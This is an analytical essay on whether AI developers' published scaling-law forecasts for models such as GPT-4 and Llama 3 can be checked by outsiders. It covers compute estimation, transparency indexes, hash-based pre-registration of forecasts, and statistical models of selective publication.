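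*ScAn-Bench* tests language models only from 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so it is not evidence about very long extrapolations. Its developers warn that the trends may not hold at much larger scales. The predictor also had a typical error of 0.27, apparently in units of loss, on unseen language-model runs. That is accurate enough to rank methods but far too coarse to judge a claim of 0.2 percent.

### Measuring the result again

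When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can repeat the test instead of relying on the developer's score. For example, Meta's chart shows the largest Llama 3 model's ARC Challenge score only as a point. Outsiders could get an exact number by running the benchmark on the version of the model from before its additional training.

An outsider also needs to know how the developer ran the test. The prompt, the number of worked examples and the scoring method can each change a score by several points, as with Gemini Ultra's two results on MMLU. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often publish too little detail for others to reproduce their evaluations. It also found that none of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. An outsider might therefore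 reproduce a score without learning whether the questions were in the model's training data.

Testing a model again can give a more precise score, but not a more precise forecast. Meta's forecast for ARC Challenge is a curve on a chart, and outsiders can't tell from the weights when Meta drew it. Suppose a developer forecasts 90 percent, gets 96, then adjusts a constant in its formula and publishes a curve that ends at 95. An outsider who tests the model will get 96 percent, but can't tell from that result that the original forecast was 90.

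### Estimating compute

When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders can estimate it in two ways. With the number of active parameters and training tokens, they can use C = 6ND. Otherwise they can start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × maximum speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

The last factor is rarely public. Llama 3's training ran at about 41 percent of the chips' maximum speed in the configuration mentioned earlier. If an outsider had known every other factor, guessing 30 percent would have made their estimate 27 percent too low, and guessing 50 percent would have made it 22 percent too high. The number of chips and the length of the run are usually much harder to guess, and errors in the factors multiply. If the guesses for both are half the true values, the result is a quarter of the true value.

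One outside estimate described earlier was about 11 percent too low for DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, and another was lower than Epoch AI's uncertain figure for GPT-4 by a factor of almost four. Based on these, I expect an error of 10 to 30 percent when the model's size and token count are public and the architecture is conventional, and a factor of two to four when they are not.

Either error in the compute estimate is large enough to affect a check of these forecasts. Under the invented law from the first section, the large run has a loss of 1.50. A compute estimate that is 30 percent too high lowers the predicted loss by 0.013, or 0.9 percent, and one that is too low by a factor of four raises it by 0.074, or 5 percent. An outsider with only a rough compute estimate could therefore notice a forecast that was badly wrong, but could not confirm a reported forecast error below 1 percent.

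### What companies disclose about compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the third edition, from December 2025. The researchers had changed many of the questions and made several stricter, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. The business magazine Exame was still reporting these results in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*.

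Nine of the 100 questions are about compute. They cover the final training run, total compute including experiments, the length of training, the hardware and its provider, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how compute is divided among teams. According to Wan and colleagues, training compute is one of the topics on which companies disclose least. Companies have also stopped making some disclosures. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but it published no such figure for the 2025 edition, although it had one of the three highest overall scores.

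Outsiders often cannot use C = 6ND to estimate training compute either, because the formula requires the model's size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release model weights, but all three scored in the bottom half.

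These scores are for newer models than most of those discussed here. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The center's earlier assessment, *OpenAI* (2024), gives GPT-4 zero points for compute, hardware, training time and the amount of data. OpenAI could have earned the compute point with a figure rounded to one significant digit, such as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rivals would have learned little more from that than from Epoch AI's estimate.

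None of the index's 100 questions covers whether a company forecast its model's performance, so a company could get a perfect score without publishing a forecast. But the index does record a change that makes published forecasts less likely. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, the type of document in which Meta had published its forecast for Llama 3.

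Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics, and suggest considering regulation. The rules in force require some disclosure of compute, but mostly to regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and provide it on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, with an exemption for some open models. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Neither duty makes the figure public or covers forecasts of loss and benchmark scores. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to requiring such forecasts, because companies that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence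 Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a report when they release one, but the report need not include the compute or a performance forecast.

### Proving a date with a hash

A developer can prove that it made a forecast by a certain date without revealing the forecast. It needs a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the file can compute the string at once, but there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file that gives the same string. The procedure has three steps:

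1. The developer writes the forecast in a file, together with the exact test, the scoring method and a long random number.
2. Before training starts, it publishes the hash of the file in a place where someone else records the date.
3. After training, it publishes the file. Readers compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number in the file keeps rivals from working out the forecast from the hash. If the developer gives the loss to three decimal places, there are only 2,001 possible values between 1.000 and 3.000. Without the random number, a rival who knew the file's wording could hash the file with each value in a moment and see which one matched. A long enough random number creates too many possibilities to try.

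A published hash of the GPT-4 forecasts would have proved that they existed by a certain date, though readers would still have needed evidence of when training began. A developer can also publish a separate hash of its small-run results and fitting script. It could then reveal the forecast to everyone but show the results and script only to an auditor, who could confirm that they hadn't changed since the hash was published.

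However, a hash does not stop a developer from opening only the files whose forecasts were accurate. Suppose a developer expects a loss between 1.40 and 1.60. It writes 21 files, with forecasts of 1.40, 1.41 and so on up to 1.60, and publishes their hashes. When the run ends, it opens the file closest to the result and never mentions the others. If the loss is in that range, the opened forecast will be wrong by at most 0.005, or about 0.3 percent, and its date will be genuine. A developer could do the same less deliberately by hashing ten benchmark forecasts separately and opening the four that came close.

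A developer can let readers see whether it has revealed only some of its forecasts by publishing one numbered list of hashes for each run, naming the target next to each hash, and promising to reveal every forecast by a fixed date. If it made ten forecasts and revealed four, readers would know which six were missing. Such a list discloses more than a bare hash, because it shows that a run is planned and what the developer intends to measure. Hiding the labels would keep that information private, but readers could no longer tell which run each unrevealed forecast belonged to.

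A developer could still keep a second list of forecasts. Nobody can prove that such a list does not exist, but a developer can make it useless by announcing in advance the one place where it will register all its forecasts. Readers could then disregard any forecast from outside that register and count every entry still sealed after the deadline as a miss.

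## Would a failed forecast have been published?

OpenAI and Meta kept no public register of forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3, so readers saw only the forecasts the companies chose to publish. How misleading such a record is depends on how often forecasts succeed and how much more likely a developer is to publish a success than a failure.

### A simple model of selection

Let q be the share of a developer's forecasts that succeed. The developer publishes a success with probability s and a failure with probability f. Then:

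published success rate = qs / (qs + (1 - q)f)

Suppose a developer makes 100 forecasts and half of them succeed. If it publishes 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, readers see 45 successes and 5 failures. The success rate among published forecasts is then 90 percent, although the rate among all forecasts is 50 percent.

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

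published odds = (q / (1 - q)) · (s / f)

How much selective publication distorts the record depends only on the ratio of s, the share of successful forecasts a developer publishes, to f, the share of failed forecasts it publishes. A developer that publishes 9 percent of its successes and 1 percent of its failures distorts the record exactly as much as one that publishes 90 percent and 10 percent.

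| True success rate | Published rate if s = f | If s is 3 times f | If s is 9 times f | If s is 90 times f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99.7% |

In the last column, a poor method and a good one have almost the same published record.

How strongly silence suggests failure depends on the absolute values of s and f, the shares of successful and failed forecasts that a developer publishes. Suppose half of a developer's forecasts succeed. If it publishes 90 percent of its successes and 10 percent of its failures, only 10 percent of its unpublished forecasts were successful. If it instead publishes 9 percent of its successes and 1 percent of its failures, that figure rises to 48 percent. Silence from a company that rarely publishes any forecasts is therefore very weak evidence of failure.

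### Ten benchmarks and one chart

A developer can also select within a single run by forecasting several benchmarks and showing only a forecast that proved accurate. Suppose it forecasts ten benchmarks, and each forecast has an independent 40 percent chance of being accurate. On average six forecasts will miss, but the developer has a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.6^10) of having at least one accurate forecast to show.

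In practice, forecast errors are correlated across benchmarks, because a developer that misjudges how much the large run will improve overall tends to be wrong in the same direction on all of them. In the extreme case, all ten forecasts succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 40 percent. In an intermediate case, each forecast might have a 70 percent chance of success in the half of runs that go as planned and a 10 percent chance in the other half. Each forecast would still succeed 40 percent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 83 percent.

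Correlation also makes a success on one benchmark evidence about the others, but much weaker evidence if the developer picked that benchmark after seeing the results. In the last example, if the developer names one benchmark in advance and that forecast succeeds, each of the other nine has a 62.5 percent chance of having succeeded too. If the developer picks a success after seeing all ten results, the average chance for the others is 43 percent. Meta does not say when it chose ARC Challenge, so readers can't tell which case is closer to Llama 3.

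### How often benchmark forecasts succeed

Academic studies give very different values for q. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three datasets and forecast the share of questions that a 6.9-billion-parameter model would get wrong. The table gives each forecast's error as a percentage of the actual share.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
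| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

A developer that had trained on RefinedWeb could have published the OpenBookQA forecast, which was off by 1.9 percent, and omitted the HellaSwag forecast, which was off by 82 percent.

The average is easier to forecast because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out. But the error of 0.05 percent also depends on which models the fit includes. Gadre and colleagues also reported that the error rose to 10.64 percent when they left out the largest model in the fit, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

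Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 (39 percent) of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had started from improved smoothly and predictably. The trend could also depend on the details of the experiment. A second project had tested ten of the same tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho show three on which the two projects produced different trends. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other, which used more answer options per question.

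The 39 percent describes the shape of trends rather than the accuracy of forecasts, so it is not a direct estimate of q. It also includes tasks on which small models barely beat guessing, which a careful developer might never try to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that better techniques may yet solve the problem, and that the two projects may share unknown biases.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent and the most likely wrong answer 20 percent. A larger model gives them 40 and 45 percent. The log-likelihood of the right answer has improved, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

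In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly performance on individual questions correlates with training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the benchmark in Meta's forecast, the log-likelihood of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Converting probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlations further. Some of the noise in single questions should average out over a whole benchmark, which may be why forecasts of the overall ARC Challenge score have done well.

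Krajewski and colleagues found benchmark accuracy much more predictable. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, their direct law predicted larger models' accuracy with an average error below 3 percentage points on 11 of 12 benchmarks and below 2 points on 8. In their comparison, the direct law's error was about a third of that of the two-step methods, although the two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs better. A close fit to small models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

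They state clearly that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and that it holds for a fixed data mix. Their models trained only on general web text scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. Their test also extrapolated over a much shorter range than Meta's.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including Lourie and Cho, trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from the first fifth of its training run. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given the true later losses. Predicting from a partial run is easier than forecasting before training begins. The network also gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of results contained 77.6 percent. If developers published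 such ranges, readers would know in advance what counts as a miss.

Without an agreed definition of a miss, the success rate depends heavily on where one draws the line.

| Experiments | What counts as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gadre and colleagues, single tasks | Error within 10% of the share of wrong answers | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Gadre and colleagues, single tasks | Within 20% | 7 of 12 (58%) |
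| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Smooth, predictable trend | 18 of 46 (39%) |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Average error below 2 points | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Average error below 3 points | 11 of 12 (92%) |

If developers were nine times as likely to publish a successful forecast as a failed one, a true success rate of 25 percent would appear as 75 percent among published forecasts, and a true rate of 92 percent would appear as 99 percent. Readers could not use a handful of published forecasts to tell which true rate was correct.

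These studies concern models straight after pre-training. Finished models are probably harder to forecast, since *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* attributes large differences among models with similar training compute to post-training. Loss is easier to forecast. Gadre and colleagues came within 0.7 percent for both their large models, so selective publication is less of a worry for OpenAI's loss forecast than for a forecast of one benchmark.

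### Press accounts of disappointing models

The other unknown, f, is much harder to estimate, because a forecast that a company keeps to itself leaves no public record. The closest evidence is press reports about large models that disappointed the companies that trained them. Bloomberg News described three in November 2024, in a story that NDTV ran as *OpenAI Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. The Wall Street Journal described a fourth, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, in *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025).

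| Model | What unnamed people told reporters | The company's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5 | It missed the desired performance, and struggled with coding questions it had not seen in training | Declined to comment |
| An upcoming version of Google's Gemini | It was not living up to internal expectations | "Pleased with the progress we're seeing" |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | It beat the older version, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost | Declined to comment, but pointed to an interview with its chief executive |
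| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Engineers struggled to improve it, and staff doubted that the gains justified a release | Declined to comment |

*Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025), published in Fortune, relied on the Journal's reporting, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence about Behemoth.

None of these accounts includes a numerical forecast, and a product can disappoint even when the forecast was accurate. Under the invented law from the first section, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.63 to 1.50. A developer could predict 1.50, get 1.50, and still decide that the improvement was not worth ten times the cost. A developer could also miss its forecast badly and still have the best model on the market.

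The account of Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to describing a missed forecast, because it compares the model's gain with the gain expected from its size. But the expectation may have been about value for money. Anthropic said it removed the model from parts of its website to show only available and benchmarked models. In the interview, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company still planned to release the model. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe, and said he would bet that they would continue but was not certain.

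Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) dispute the story in *Scaling Laws*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They claim that Claude 3.5 Opus scaled as it should have, and that Anthropic kept it private because using it to improve a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more economical. They name no source and give no scores. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model can follow its scaling law and still be too expensive to sell.

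Two people told Bloomberg that a shortage of coding data was part of the problem with Orion. Such a shortage could well make a forecast wrong, because small runs need much less data and might not be affected by it. But there is no evidence that OpenAI had used small runs to forecast a higher coding score.

These reports therefore cannot provide a value for f. They do suggest that companies avoid publicly discussing disappointing runs while still deciding what to do with the model. If one of those runs had also missed a forecast, outsiders would probably not have learned of the miss at the time.

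### Selection on a public leaderboard

Selective reporting of results is better documented than selective reporting of forecasts. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

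"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private versions of a model in parallel, without having to publish the scores of the versions they dropped. It counts 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. The abstract on the NeurIPS website gives the same number but attributes it only to "one provider".

Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings differed only by chance, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors too high. If some versions really are better, choosing the best also improves the product, so part of the gain is real.

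In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, disputes the study's claim that testing before release can raise a rating by more than 100 points, and says the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. LMArena also denies that submitting several versions automatically gives a company an advantage, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It adds that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company cannot simply report the highest score from its tests.

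Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, objected that this reply doesn't address the main point, which is that a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score. His objection is sound, although votes cast after release could correct a rating that was high by luck, if the site gives them enough weight.

Singh and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and they are not the only source on Meta's conduct. The two Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 initially did well on the leaderboard. Dow Jones reports that the version Meta submitted was not the one it released to the public, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that Meta had optimized the submitted version for the test. The leaderboard's representatives said Meta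 should have made this clearer.

This shows that companies publish selectively when the rules allow it and a good result is valuable. It doesn't show that Meta selected its Llama 3 forecast in the same way, because a leaderboard rating is a marketing tool in a way that a chart in the middle of a long technical report is not. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish the scores of all submitted versions, including private ones. A complete register of forecasts follows the same principle.

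### A comparison with psychology

Registered reports in psychology give a rough measure of how much the published record can change when journals commit to publishing studies before the results exist. For these reports, a journal reviews the research question and methods, and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers, and found that 44 percent of the registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

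If the true success rate were 44 percent in both groups and selective publication explained the entire gap, ordinary studies with positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as those with negative results. The real ratio is probably lower, because researchers without a registered plan can also turn a failure into an apparent success by changing the analysis, and because many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings, so their hypotheses may have been less likely to be true.

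The comparison shows that almost all of a field's published predictions can succeed while more than half of its registered predictions fail. It also shows that researchers will publish many failures when the decision to publish is made before the results are known. The ratio does not apply directly to AI developers, who do not depend on journals and rarely publish forecasts.

### Reasons to expect candor

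OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 fell short of its forecast on the easiest coding problems, and Meta disclosed that its forecast had slightly underestimated Llama 3, so f was not zero for either company. OpenAI's disclosure is the stronger evidence because its model did worse than predicted. In 2026 Williams and colleagues at OpenAI went further and reported that their first registered hypothesis about model misbehavior had failed. But that was in a research paper about a method, and a failed forecast would be more embarrassing in a flagship model's launch report.

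Developers also have good reason to forecast honestly for their own use, since a company that fools itself about an expensive training run wastes its own money. This is a reason to expect a high q, but it is weak evidence about f, because a company can keep an honest internal record and publish only part of it.

Using forecasts to catch faults can make the forecasts look more accurate in the published record than they were. When a run drifts from its forecast, a sensible developer stops it, looks for the fault and restarts. If this happens in three runs out of ten and the developer repairs all three, all ten finished runs will match their forecasts, though only seven did so without intervention. Readers need to know about the restarts to judge how often the forecast was right the first time.

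Developers can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Publishing a failed forecast may reveal that a new architecture or data source stops working at scale, which would save rivals the expense of testing it themselves. If secrecy reduced s and f by the same factor, the published success rate would not change.

Failed forecasts are likely to go unpublished more often than successful ones. Developers usually publish forecasts in reports about models they release, and a run that goes badly may never lead to a release. Suppose a developer reports the forecast for every model it releases, but releases 90 percent of the models that meet their forecasts and 30 percent of those that miss. If half of its forecasts succeed, its published success rate will be 75 percent, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

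On this evidence, OpenAI and Meta would probably have published a small miss on a model they were about to release, but probably not a large miss on one they had abandoned.

### Why the number of attempts matters

How strongly a single published success supports a forecasting method depends on how many forecasts the developer made. The table compares a poor method, whose forecasts succeed 10 percent of the time, with a good one, whose forecasts succeed 80 percent of the time. It shows how likely each is to produce at least one success to publish, if the attempts are independent.

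| Forecasts made | Poor method | Good method | Good method's chance divided by poor method's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 96% | Practically 100% | 1.04 |

A successful forecast is good evidence for the method if it was the only one the developer made, but almost worthless as evidence if the developer made 30 and published only that one. Readers who don't know how many forecasts were made can't estimate the developer's success rate or typical error, so they can't tell how much to trust its next forecast.

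Reporting the size of a forecast's error can partly make up for this, because very accurate forecasts are hard to produce by luck. Suppose a method's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percent. A single forecast then has a 4 percent chance of landing within 0.2 percent of the result, as Marin's forecast for Delphi did. The chance of at least one forecast that close is 33 percent in 10 attempts and 87 percent in 50. A skeptic who attributes Delphi's result to selection would have to suppose that Marin made dozens of forecasts and hid the rest, which would be difficult for a project that conducts its experiments in public. Readers cannot make this calculation for GPT-4 and Llama 3, because they know neither the size of the error nor the number of forecasts.
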